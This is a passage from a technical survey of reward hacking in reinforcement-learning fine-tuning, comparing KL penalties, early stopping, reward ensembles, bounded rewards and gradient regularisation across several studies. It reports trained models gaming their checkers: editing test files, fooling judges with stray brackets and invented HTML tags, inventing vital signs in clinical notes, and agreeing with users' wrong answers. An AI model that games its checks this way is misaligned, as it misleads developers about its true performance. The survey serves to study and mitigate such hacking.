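The formula for the optimum also makes it possible to predict true performance without training. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, show that at the optimum

change in true reward = Cov( true reward, exp( r / β ) / Z ),

where the covariance is over the reference model's answers. Developers can sample those answers, score them with the proxy and with a trusted measure, and estimate the result for every β. In the paper's tests of the estimator, which used one reward model for both roles, fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, although small values of β needed more.

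This method can miss rare hacks. If the reference model hacks once in 10,000 answers, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no hacks, in which case the estimate will show no danger. Yet in the worked example, with a hack reward of 1.5 and a β of 0.05, that hack would make up 88% of answers at the optimum.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compare training on the proxy with training on the true reward at the same β. The difference depends on the exponential of the proxy's error divided by β. In the worked example, it grows from 1 point at β = 1 to 13 points at 0.3 and 83 points at 0.1. Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons are especially vulnerable to this problem, because the comparisons record which answer people prefer but not by how much. Averaging several reward models removes their independent errors but not the ones they share.

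### What a penalty cannot guarantee

A KL penalty uses only the proxy reward and the reference model, and neither identifies which of the answers accepted by the checker are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that if the checker accepts every correct answer, no method that uses only the checker's verdicts and the training record can always reduce hacks without also reducing correct answers.

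The proof swaps the labels on accepted answers, so that every correct answer counts as a hack and every hack counts as correct. The checker would give the same rewards, so training would proceed identically. But any update that made hacks rarer under the original labels would make correct answers rarer under the swapped ones.

The worked example has the same ambiguity. If the answer that starts at 1% and earns 1.5 were an unusually good solution, and the one that starts at 30% were the hack, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.1 would raise true performance from 14% to 83%. A KL penalty helps only if most of the high-scoring answers that the reference model rarely gives are hacks. That may be a reasonable assumption for a particular task, and the theorem does not rule out that the penalty would help there.

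The penalty does limit the total amount of change. Moya and colleagues show that if exact training starts at the reference model, the KL divergence cannot exceed (1 − starting pass rate)/β. The probability of a hack can then differ from its reference value by at most √(KL/2). This guarantee is too weak to be useful in the worked example. With a hack reward of 1 and β = 1, it allows the probability of a hack to rise by up to 59 percentage points, but the actual rise is under 1 point. Guaranteeing a rise of at most 5 points would require a β of about 138, and the correct share would then rise by less than 0.2 points.

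### Where training departs from the optimum

Real training rarely reaches the theoretical maximum reward for a given KL divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained models to summarise posts and to answer harmful requests safely, using GRPO and two other common methods. All three achieved much less reward than this maximum. Picking the best of many sampled answers came close to it, but needed almost 10,000 samples per prompt at the highest divergences.

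With a small β, a much worse model can also score almost as well as the optimum on the penalised objective. A model scores below the optimum by β times its KL divergence from the optimum. In the example where correct answers and hacks both earn 1, a β of 0.01 gives an optimum with 97% correct answers and a score of about 0.99. A model that gave only hacks would score just 0.034 lower.

The path training takes therefore determines which of these models it reaches. *Wrong the Same Way* examines training by small gradient steps without a penalty. When two answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the more probable one grows faster, so the odds shift further in its favor. This helps if correct answers start out more common than hacks and hurts if they start out rarer.

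Prompts also affect one another because they share the model's parameters. Training on a prompt where a wrong answer is accepted makes that answer more likely on other prompts, and training on one where it is rejected makes it less likely. Under simplifying assumptions, the wrong answer becomes more likely relative to the correct one when the share of prompts where it is accepted exceeds the model's current pass rate. Hack rates drifted from their starting values in the paper's multiplication experiment.

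Moya and colleagues found a much larger departure. They fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers to a digit-replacement task, then trained it with GRPO. If the ratio of correct answers to hacks had stayed at one to one, about half of the final answers would have been correct. Instead, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The prompts contained a hint that the model could copy to produce a hack, which may have made hacking much easier to learn than the task. A correction that used true labels for a quarter of the accepted answers raised the correct share to 95.2%.

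The formula also assumes that training can adjust the probability of each answer separately, but a model may be unable to predict which of its honest attempts will succeed. Suppose that before training, 99% of its answers are honest attempts, which succeed 40% of the time, and 1% are hacks, which always pass the checker. If training can change only how often the model chooses each approach, honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.4 and hacks earn 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal model then hacks 80% of the time. If it could select its successful attempts directly, hacks would make up only 2.5% of accepted answers. A KL penalty can therefore help on hard problems even when the checker gives hacks and correct answers the same reward.

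Two procedures with the same theoretical optimum can produce different true rewards. Some developers periodically reset the reference model by replacing it with the current model. Solving the penalised problem k times with penalty weight β, with a reset after each solution, should give the same result as solving it once with weight β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two procedures in RLHF experiments. They reached similar proxy rewards, but true reward was significantly higher with the resets.

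## What experiments with KL penalties found

In theory, a KL penalty can raise or lower true performance, depending on how often the reference model hacks and how well the hacks score. Experiments have shown both effects, and in some the penalty made no visible difference to hacking. The results differ partly because some experiments use the end of an unpenalised run as the baseline, while others use its best checkpoint.

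### Penalties and early stopping

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how true reward changes as a model moves away from its starting point. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This model labelled 90,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model against these proxies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

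Without a KL penalty, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the following curve fits the results well:

gold score = d × (a − b · ln d).

The starting model scores zero, and *a* and *b* depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). A model at *x* times the peak distance has x · (1 − ln x) times the peak gain, whatever the values of *a* and *b*.

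| KL divergence, relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | 68% |
| 25% | 85% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% |
| 200% | 92% |
| 400% | 61% |
| 1,000% | −48% |

Stopping somewhat before or after the peak loses little performance, but a model that goes far past it ends up worse than it started. The curve is probably wrong very close to the starting model, where its slope becomes infinite.

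Gao and colleagues then added KL penalties of several strengths, using a proxy the same size as the model. Stronger penalties made the model settle at a smaller divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without a penalty. A penalised run therefore ended with about the same gold score as an unpenalised run stopped early at that divergence. By the curve above, a penalty that holds the model at a quarter of the peak's divergence loses 15% of the peak gain, and one that lets it reach four times the peak's divergence loses 39%.

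These results suggest that a well-chosen penalty can match the unpenalised run's best checkpoint but not beat it. In the RLHF experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the best KL weight far outscored unpenalised training, but this doesn't conflict with these results because the comparison was with the end of the unpenalised run.

The penalty also made the proxy more misleading. At equal divergence, the penalised models had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised ones but no higher gold scores. For this reason, Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments.

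Even their unpenalised baseline had some restraint, because PPO discourages each update from moving the model far from its recent version, which also slows its drift from the starting model. This indirect restraint seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, and the researchers did not know why. They warned that the result may be sensitive to the training settings. They gave no seed count or intervals for the penalised runs, so they could have missed a change of a few percent in the gold score at a given divergence.

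A similar curve appears with direct alignment algorithms, which have no separate reward model. They train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers while limiting its divergence from a reference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The curve from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic. Models with a smaller KL budget also relied more on simple features such as answer length. A tight limit on divergence may therefore affect which flaw a model exploits as well as how far it exploits it.

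### A repeat with newer models

Liu and colleagues tested KL penalties with the same kind of design in 2026. They trained Llama 3.1 8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave scores without reasoning first, and set β to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. The gold judge scored the model's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts on a scale from 0 to 9. The model hacked the training judge in a similar way at every β, which lowered its gold scores.

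The researchers write that models with a β above 0.01 reached high scores from the training judge. They may have meant below 0.01, since a stronger penalty should make high proxy scores harder to reach. If so, the stronger penalties limited the proxy reward without preventing the hacking.

Even the largest β may have been weak for this setup. Liu and colleagues used a version of GRPO that divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If one answer scores one standard deviation above another, the formula for the optimum at β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better-scoring answer relative to the other by exp(1/0.1), or about 22,000. This is a rough guide because the standard deviation changes during training, but it suggests that a much larger β could have produced a different result.

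KL penalties up to 0.1 failed to prevent severe hacking with this model and judge. The experiment provides little evidence about small losses of true performance, because the results are curves with no stated number of seeds and every run includes a hack whose effect would hide a loss of a few percent. The sweep also left out the judges that reasoned before scoring, so it did not test whether a penalty would have prevented the fake refusals those judges rewarded.

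In both studies, better proxies helped more than penalties. Larger proxy reward models led to higher peak gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and larger judges led to higher peaks and later hacking in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The penalty mainly affected how far the model moved along the curve, while a better proxy raised the curve.

### A penalty that preserved hacks

The clearest evidence that a KL penalty can reduce true performance comes from *Wrong the Same Way*, the November 2026 study that applied the equal-odds result to pass/fail checkers. Its task is small enough for researchers to compute true performance exactly.

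Each of the 64 prompts asks for the product of two digits from 2 to 9. The model can give any of 100 two-digit answers, and the software lists the probability of every answer to every prompt at each measurement. The scores therefore have no sampling error and vary randomly only between seeds.

For each prompt, the checker accepts the correct product and one planted wrong answer. For 3 × 4, for example, it might accept both 12 and 17. The study varies how many prompts share the same planted answer. At one extreme, each of the 64 prompts has its own, and at the other, all 64 share one. The checker makes the same number of errors in both cases.

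The model is a two-layer transformer with about 102,000 parameters. Supervised training first gave it a high chance of solving some prompts and almost no chance of solving others, and taught it to give the planted answers occasionally. After this training, it was correct 44.1% of the time. Planted answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers, averaged over prompts. Reinforcement learning then ran for 400 steps with ten seeds. The table shows the results without a KL penalty.

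| Planted wrong answers | Share of accepted answers that are hacks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A different one for each prompt | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| The same one for all prompts | 16.0% | 84.0% |

Training removed most of the hacks when each prompt had its own planted answer. Only one of the 64 prompts accepted each planted answer, and training on the other 63 made the answer less likely on that prompt too. When all prompts accepted the same wrong answer, training on the other prompts did not have this effect, and the final share of hacks ranged from 2% with one seed to 56% with another.

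The KL experiment compared six values of β, the weight of the KL penalty, with ten seeds for each. When each prompt had a different planted answer, accuracy was 97.8% without a penalty and 82.1% at β = 0.3. Training without the penalty would have removed the hacks, but the penalty returned their share to its starting value.

The formula for the optimum, applied to the supervised stage's target probabilities, gives an accuracy of 82% at β = 0.3, almost the same as the measured result, with 11% hacks and 7% answers that the checker rejects. A much smaller β would eliminate nearly all the rejected answers at the optimum, but hacks would still make up 12.8% of accepted answers, so accuracy would be about 87%. About 5 of the 15.7 points lost therefore come from rejected answers that the penalty kept, and the other 11 come from hacks that unpenalised training would have removed.

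If training reaches the optimum, reducing β therefore recovers only the 5 points. Training with a very small β may never reach it, and could then keep most of the benefit of unpenalised training.

The penalty could easily have the opposite effect when all prompts share the planted answer. The penalised optimum is again about 82%, close to the 84.0% that the model reached without a penalty. But at the next higher learning rate, unpenalised training raised the share of hacks with every seed, by an average of 60 percentage points. With plain gradient descent in place of the usual optimiser, accuracy fell to zero. A penalty that kept hacks near their starting share would have helped greatly in those runs. A developer could not have detected the problem with the higher learning rate from the checker's score, because the checker accepted nearly every answer at both rates.

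This study could probably have detected a fairly small loss of accuracy. Across ten seeds, the standard error of the change in the share of hacks was 0.4 percentage points in the unpenalised runs with a different planted answer for each prompt. However, the text gives accuracies for only two of the six values of β, so we can't tell from it how large the penalty can be before accuracy falls by more than a negligible amount. Accuracy without a penalty also depended on the learning rate, and was only 27.5% on the same version of the task when the rate was ten times higher.

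The results may not carry over to large models. The answers are only two tokens long, and the researchers planted the hacks instead of letting the model discover them. A shared hack in this setting is a single string, whereas a language model might use the same strategy in many forms. *Wrong the Same Way* suggests that mistakes in leaky test suites tend to be specific to one problem, while editing a test file works on every problem. If so, a KL penalty would be more likely to help against test editing than against incorrect programs that pass a particular weak test. Nobody has measured this kind of sharing in a large model and its checker.

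### Image generators

In one case involving image generators, the KL penalty clearly improved held-out quality. *GARDO* fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a text-to-image model, with GRPO. One proxy reward, GenEval, uses object detection to check whether a picture contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. The held-out measures include HPSv3 and PickScore, two models trained to predict which pictures people prefer, and the diversity of pictures made from the same prompt. These held-out measures all use 200 prompts from a separate benchmark.

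The table gives results after 2,000 steps. The last row is a selective penalty that the same study introduces.

| Training | GenEval (proxy) | HPSv3 | PickScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 22.06 | 15.91 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 21.73 |
| Selective penalty | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 24.95 |

Unpenalised training produced noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds that still passed the object checks. The KL penalty prevented this damage and raised both preference scores above their starting values. Results were similar with a second proxy, which checked whether the model could draw requested words legibly. After 600 steps, the penalty lowered that proxy from 0.92 to 0.86 and raised HPSv3 from 8.32 to 9.89.

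The GenEval score was 13 points lower with the penalty than without it. Developers do want a model that draws the right number of objects, so this is a loss of true performance to the extent that the extra points reflected real ability. Some evidence comes from a counting experiment in which models trained on prompts with one to nine objects had to draw ten or eleven. The starting model could almost never do this.

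| Training | 1–9 objects (trained) | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| No penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |
| Selective penalty | 77% | 38% | 18% |

At β = 0.04, the model kept only 27% of the unpenalised gain on the trained counts and 30% of the gain on ten objects, a count not used in training. The penalty therefore limited the learning of a skill that would have carried over to new prompts. At β = 0.01, the model kept 57% of the gain on the trained counts but 96% of the gain on ten objects.

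That last result doesn't show that β = 0.01 was harmless. *GARDO* reports no seeds or intervals, so the true difference could be larger than the one point measured, or in the opposite direction. The counts probably also come from the same kind of object detector that supplied the reward, so a picture that fools the detector would score well on new prompts too.

With DiffusionNFT, a different training algorithm, longer training recovered most of the proxy reward lost to a KL penalty. After 400 steps with a penalty of β = 0.04, the model's GenEval score, the proxy reward, was 0.72, compared with 0.94 for unpenalised training. After 1,200 steps, the penalised model had reached 0.90. Its HPSv3 score, which measures picture quality, fell from 11.51 to 10.04 over the extra steps, but this was still above the starting model's 9.70 and far above the unpenalised model's 5.66.

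### Penalising only suspicious outputs

An ordinary KL penalty restrains the model on every output, including those the proxy scores correctly. The selective method applies the penalty to only about 10% of pictures, chosen by comparing the proxy with two other reward models:

suspicion = share of the batch that the picture beats on the proxy − average share that it beats on the other two.

A picture that scores higher than 95% of its batch on the proxy, but higher than an average of only 30% on the other two models, has a suspicion of 0.65. A picture that scores higher than 95% on all three has a suspicion of zero, so the method would normally leave it unpenalised. The fine-tuned model can therefore learn from most high-scoring pictures without a penalty.

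The method also resets the reference model during training and gives more weight to good pictures that differ from others made for the same prompt. With all three parts, it matched unpenalised training on GenEval and avoided most of the damage to the preference scores. But its HPSv3 score of 9.27 was lower than the scores of both the starting model and the model trained with the ordinary KL penalty. Without the extra weight for diversity, the score was 8.61. In the DiffusionNFT experiment, where both were trained for 400 steps, the full method did better than the ordinary penalty, scoring 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3.

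These experiments suggest that some of the learning lost to a KL penalty could be kept. They don't show how much of the improvement comes from choosing which pictures to penalise, because the main comparisons don't test that choice separately from the reference resets. The methods also use different values of β in the GRPO experiments. Two further quality scores in the study come from the same reward models that the selective method uses to choose which pictures to penalise, so they are not fully held out for that method. It does not use HPSv3 or PickScore to make that choice.

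### Current use of the penalty

Many recent language-model experiments use no KL penalty. Liu and colleagues left it out when training both their judges and the models those judges scored, because they saw no improvement from adding it. *Wrong the Same Way* describes a small or absent KL term as common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. KL penalties remain a standard defence in image generation, and *GARDO* names DPOK and Flow-GRPO as training methods that include them.

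Researchers give different reasons for removing or weakening the penalty. Liu and colleagues found no benefit from it, which is only a practical reason to leave out a setting that needs tuning. Gao and colleagues found a wider gap between proxy and gold scores with the penalty. Of the three, only *GARDO* argues that the penalty reduces performance, because it slows learning and ties the model to a reference that is usually worse than what training could reach.

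Training without a KL penalty doesn't always harm held-out quality. In *EasyTune*, Tan, Weng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that generate human movement from text descriptions, with no KL term in the objective. The reward came from a model that scores how well a movement matches its description. The Fréchet inception distance, a separate measure that compares the statistics of generated and real movements, fell from 0.473 to 0.132 for one starting model and from 0.073 to 0.069 for a stronger one (lower is better). The first model's diversity score moved from 9.72 to 9.47, closer to the 9.50 of real movements. The main comparisons include no run with a KL penalty, so they can't show whether a penalty would have reduced these gains.

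## Other forms of conservative training

A KL penalty discourages any large change from the reference model, even where the proxy reward is reliable. Other conservative methods are more selective. Some discount reward that reward models disagree about, some discount reward far above what ordinary answers earn, and others discount reward that the model can reach only by drifting far from its starting point. All of them reduce true performance when the reward they discount was accurate.

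### Early stopping

The simplest method is to stop training before true performance falls. The timing doesn't have to be exact, because the curve Gao and colleagues fitted is fairly flat around its peak.

Developers can't tell from the proxy reward where true performance peaks. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The reward model's score rose continuously, but results on external benchmarks eventually declined. Developers can instead measure true performance at intervals, but once they use a measure to decide when to stop training, it is no longer a held-out test.

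Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, take a stopping signal from inside the reward model. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each prompt and answer into a short vector, typically of 128 numbers, and computes the score from that vector. Its training maximises

I(S; Y) − b × I(X; S | Y),

where X is the text, S the vector, Y the human preference and b a weight. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The vector should therefore keep what predicts human preferences and lose everything else. The stopping rule then works as follows:

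1. Compute the vectors for answers from the model before reinforcement learning, and find their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
2. For each new answer with vector *s*, compute d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the original answers varied little.
3. Flag the answer if *d²* is larger than 99% of the values that normally distributed vectors would produce. With 128 numbers, the threshold is about 168.
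4. Stop training when the share of flagged answers, which should start near 1%, rises sharply.

In tests with Llama 2 7B, a model stopped this way had a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4, than one trained to the end or one trained with a KL penalty.

The detector finds unusual answers, which are not always bad. Miao and colleagues found that hacked answers were mostly outliers and that normal answers stayed close to the original ones. But they had GPT-4 identify hacks by looking for repetition, excessive caution or irrelevance. A fluent, relevant but wrong answer shows none of these signs, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the detector would catch it.

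### Pessimistic scoring

Developers can also train several reward models that make different errors, and combine their scores. They can take the average, the minimum, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

combined reward = average − λ × spread,

where the spread is the standard deviation of the scores and λ sets the degree of caution. The minimum and the penalised average are pessimistic, because they lower the reward for answers that the models disagree about. This works if a hack usually fools only some of the models.

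Suppose three reward models score three answers to the same question. One answer is ordinary and sound, one is better but unusual, and one is a hack. The last four columns show the combined reward under each rule.

| Answer | True quality | Three scores | Average | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Unusual | 9 | 9, 9, 4.5 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
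| Hack | 2 | 16, 4, 4 | 8.0 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 4.0 |

The plain average ranks the hack first. A λ of 0.5 correctly ranks the unusual answer first. A λ of 1 and the minimum both rank the ordinary answer first, because the third reward model had nothing like the unusual answer in its training data and gave it a low score. This much caution raises the true quality of the top answer from 2 to 6, but the unusual answer would have raised it to 9. Under the minimum, GRPO would make the unusual answer less probable, because its reward of 4.5 is below the group's average of 4.8.

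The best answer ranks first for any λ between about 0.14 and 0.71, but developers can't find that range without knowing the true quality. If all three models gave the hack a score of 8, there would be no disagreement to penalise, and the hack would rank first at every λ.

Miao and colleagues compared models trained with InfoRM against models trained with these ensembles, again with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows InfoRM's lead on prompts that test helpfulness, which is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost, so the smaller the lead, the better the other model did.

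| Rival's reward | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard reward model | 44.6 | 66.9 | 57.7 | 20.4 |
| Average of several | 33.9 | 20.1 | 12.8 | 16.0 |
| Minimum | 26.3 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 14.5 |
| Penalised for uncertainty | 33.1 | 30.1 | 25.3 | 17.1 |
| Averaged weights (WARM) | 48.8 | 44.9 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

All three ways of combining scores did better than a single standard reward model. Taking the minimum score did better than taking the plain average with Llama 2, but worse by 19 points with Mistral and 16 points with Qwen. We would expect this if pessimism sometimes blocks good answers, but the comparison is indirect and the results have no confidence intervals.

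WARM averages the parameters of several reward models into one, so scoring an answer takes no more compute than usual. It doesn't lower an answer's score when the reward models disagree. In these tests, it helped with two of the four starting models and did slightly worse than a single reward model with the other two.

Pessimism doesn't require an ensemble. Miao and colleagues also subtract γ × d from the reward during training, where *d* is the Mahalanobis distance and γ a weight. They justify this by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, θ · s, and that the preference data determine the weights θ only up to a region around the estimate θ̂. The lowest reward that any weights in that region could give is

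θ̂ · s − √B × √(sᵀ Σ⁻¹ s),

where B sets the size of the region. Measuring *s* from the mean μ in the second term turns it into the distance penalty.

On helpfulness prompts, InfoRM's win rate didn't decline late in training even without a penalty, so there was probably little hacking to prevent. Adding the distance penalty changed little. With Llama 2, the distance-penalised model won 28.2% of comparisons with the unpenalised one and lost 24.2%. Against an InfoRM model trained with a KL penalty, the distance-penalised model won 57.0% and lost 13.0%. The KL penalty therefore seems to have reduced helpfulness considerably, although its β also had to control hacking on the harmlessness prompts in the same run.

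Miao and colleagues also cite the small share of flagged answers as evidence that the distance penalty prevents hacking. This evidence is weak, because the penalty trains the model to reduce the same distance that is used to flag answers.

### Bounded rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, discount extreme scores. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), replaces the reward model's score *r* with

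r_PAR = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − r_ref))),

where r_ref is the score of an answer from the starting model to the same prompt. Reward models usually learn from a formula in which this quantity is the probability that people prefer the new answer to the reference answer.

The new reward is 0.5 when the two answers score the same, 0.73 when the new answer scores 1 point higher, 0.982 when it scores 4 points higher and 0.9997 when it scores 8 points higher. The first point adds 0.23 to the reward, while going from 4 points to 8 adds only 0.018.

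Suppose a good answer scores 4 points above the reference and a hack scores 8 points above it. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, fully optimizing the original scores multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the hack rather than the good answer by e⁴⁰, while fully optimizing the PAR reward multiplies them by only 1.19. But if the higher-scoring answer were a real improvement, PAR would remove nearly all the incentive to prefer it to the other answer.

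Fu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B with PPO for one pass through the data and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge the results. The win rate compares the trained model with the starting model and corrects for length. MT-Bench is a separate set of conversation tasks.

| Reward used in training | Win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Original scores | 0.1% | 1.93 |
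| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running average | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping may have failed because its upper limit rises with the running average. PAR's limit is fixed.

These results are from the end of training, when the model trained on the original scores lost almost every comparison, so they don't compare PAR with that run's best checkpoint.

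Part of PAR's benefit may come from steadier training. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make this harder. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic.

PAR also makes early stopping easier. Its reward levels off as it approaches 1, and in these experiments the win rate was still high then. Developers could therefore stop training at the plateau without measuring true performance.

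### Gradient regularisation

Some hacks depend on small details of an answer. In one experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a model fooled a language-model judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. A slight change to the model's parameters might spoil such a trick and sharply lower the proxy reward, whereas a correct solution in slightly different words should earn about the same reward. The researchers therefore try to keep training in flat regions, where small parameter changes hardly affect the expected proxy reward.

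Their argument has three steps. A penalty on the size of the gradient moves training towards flat regions. In a flat region, similar answers from the model usually earn similar proxy rewards. And if similar answers also have similar true rewards, any pair of them with very different proxy rewards must include a scoring error. For a learned reward model, they prove that

extra prediction error ≥ 2 × (σ(K) − σ(D))² × P,

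where σ is the same S-shaped function that PAR uses. P is the probability that two answers sampled from the model are similar but differ by more than K in proxy reward, and D is the largest difference in true reward between similar answers, with D smaller than K. If D is 0.5, K is 3 and P is 20%, the reward model's loss in predicting preferences is at least 0.044 higher than it would be with the true reward.

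The inequality shows that sharp regions contain errors, but it doesn't rule out errors in flat regions. A model that refuses every request, or always edits the test file, could earn a high proxy reward that stays high after small changes to its parameters. The researchers acknowledge that their method could encourage hacking in such cases, although they didn't see this happen. The proof also assumes continuous outputs instead of text, and similar answers can have different true rewards, since changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong.

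The training objective becomes

expected proxy reward − (γ/2) × ‖g‖²,

where *g* is the gradient of the expected proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the penalty's own gradient exactly would be expensive, so the software estimates it. It treats the negative of the expected reward as a loss and takes these steps:

1. Sample answers, score them and compute the gradient g₁ of the loss.
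2. Move the parameters temporarily by ε × g₁, with ε set to 0.001.
3. Compute the gradient g₂ at the new position, using the same answers.
4. Return to the original parameters and update them with g₁ + γ × (g₂ − g₁)/ε.

When γ equals ε, as in the mathematics experiments, the combined gradient is g₂. Computing the second gradient raised the time for each update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds. Generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the whole step became about 1% longer.

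Resetting the reference model, which worked better than a weaker KL penalty in the same study, has a similar effect without an explicit gradient penalty. After each reset, the gradient grows and the reward rises quickly. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks, the region becomes flatter and the reward model becomes more accurate on the model's current answers. The next stage starts from there. In a summarisation task scored by a gold reward model, resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, but made little difference for Qwen2.5 1.5B (82.5% without resets, 82.0% with). Resets need many more training steps, so these gains may be smaller at equal compute.

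The next table compares the methods on general instructions. It shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 nano judged each Qwen2.5 model's answer better than the reference answer.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
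| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The researchers stopped every run early, including those without a penalty, which makes this a harder test than a comparison with a fully hacked model. But the final score is not fully held out, because GPT-4.1 nano also supplied the preferences that trained the reward model, and the researchers used win rates on the training prompts to decide when to stop. When they repeated the 1.5B experiment with different reward models, gradient regularisation helped most with the weaker ones, and resets did slightly better with the strongest.

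In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restricted the direction of updates instead. They found that a model's updates change direction much more in runs where it hacks the reward than in clean runs, so they confined the gradient to directions taken from clean training. On mathematics problems, this delayed hacking and preserved more of the model's performance.

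### Envelope sampling

*How to post-train on a surrogate*, published in October 2026, uses caution to decide which answers experts should check. Developers often correct a language-model judge with a few expert labels before training against it. If the experts label typical answers from the starting model, they will probably miss the rare answers that the judge scores too highly, and training will then make those answers common.

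Envelope sampling assumes that the judge's errors are limited in size. For each answer, it finds the highest probability that training could give it under any reward within that limit. If *p* is the answer's probability after training on the uncorrected judge, this is

p / ( p + (1 − p) × exp(−e/β) ),

where β is the weight of the KL penalty and *e* is the largest error allowed for that answer. Dividing by the total over all answers gives the probabilities for choosing which answers to label. If e/β is 3, an answer with a *p* of 0.001 rises to about 0.020, nearly twentyfold, while one with a *p* of 0.5 rises to 0.95, less than twofold. Rare answers therefore get more of the labels. In practice, developers can train a model on the uncorrected judge, sample its answers and keep the rarer ones more often.

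In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a larger Qwen model judged how complete they were. The judge overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had measured. GPT-5.6 Terra labelled eight notes in place of physicians, and another model used these labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. The table gives averages over three seeds.

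| Training | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with typical notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling raised quality by 0.095 compared with labelling typical notes (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150), but by only 0.007 compared with no training. The experiment didn't train a model directly on the reference labels, so it doesn't show how much improvement was possible.

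A second experiment does include that comparison. Qwen3.8-27B answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The researchers allowed only two answers to each question, the correct one and the user's, so they could calculate the result of training exactly. The error rate was 3.1% before training and 37.7% after training on the uncorrected judge. With 256 labels, the error rate was 2.1% when the labels were for envelope samples and still above 33% when they were for typical answers. Once all 116 possible answers had labels, the labels had completely replaced the judge, and the result matched training on the true reward. Labelling every answer took about 450 envelope samples, compared with more than 14,000 typical ones, and is possible only when there are very few answers.

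### When one correction creates another bias

Correcting one flaw in the proxy reward can push the model towards another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Reward Bias Substitution* with a common correction for reward models that favour long answers. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens, using four seeds for each value of λ. Increasing λ from 0 to 8 shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions didn't change.

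On TriviaQA, where the model has to write its own answer, accuracy fell from 56% to 41%. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and predicted correctness less well. Training without the length penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models give confident answers higher scores.

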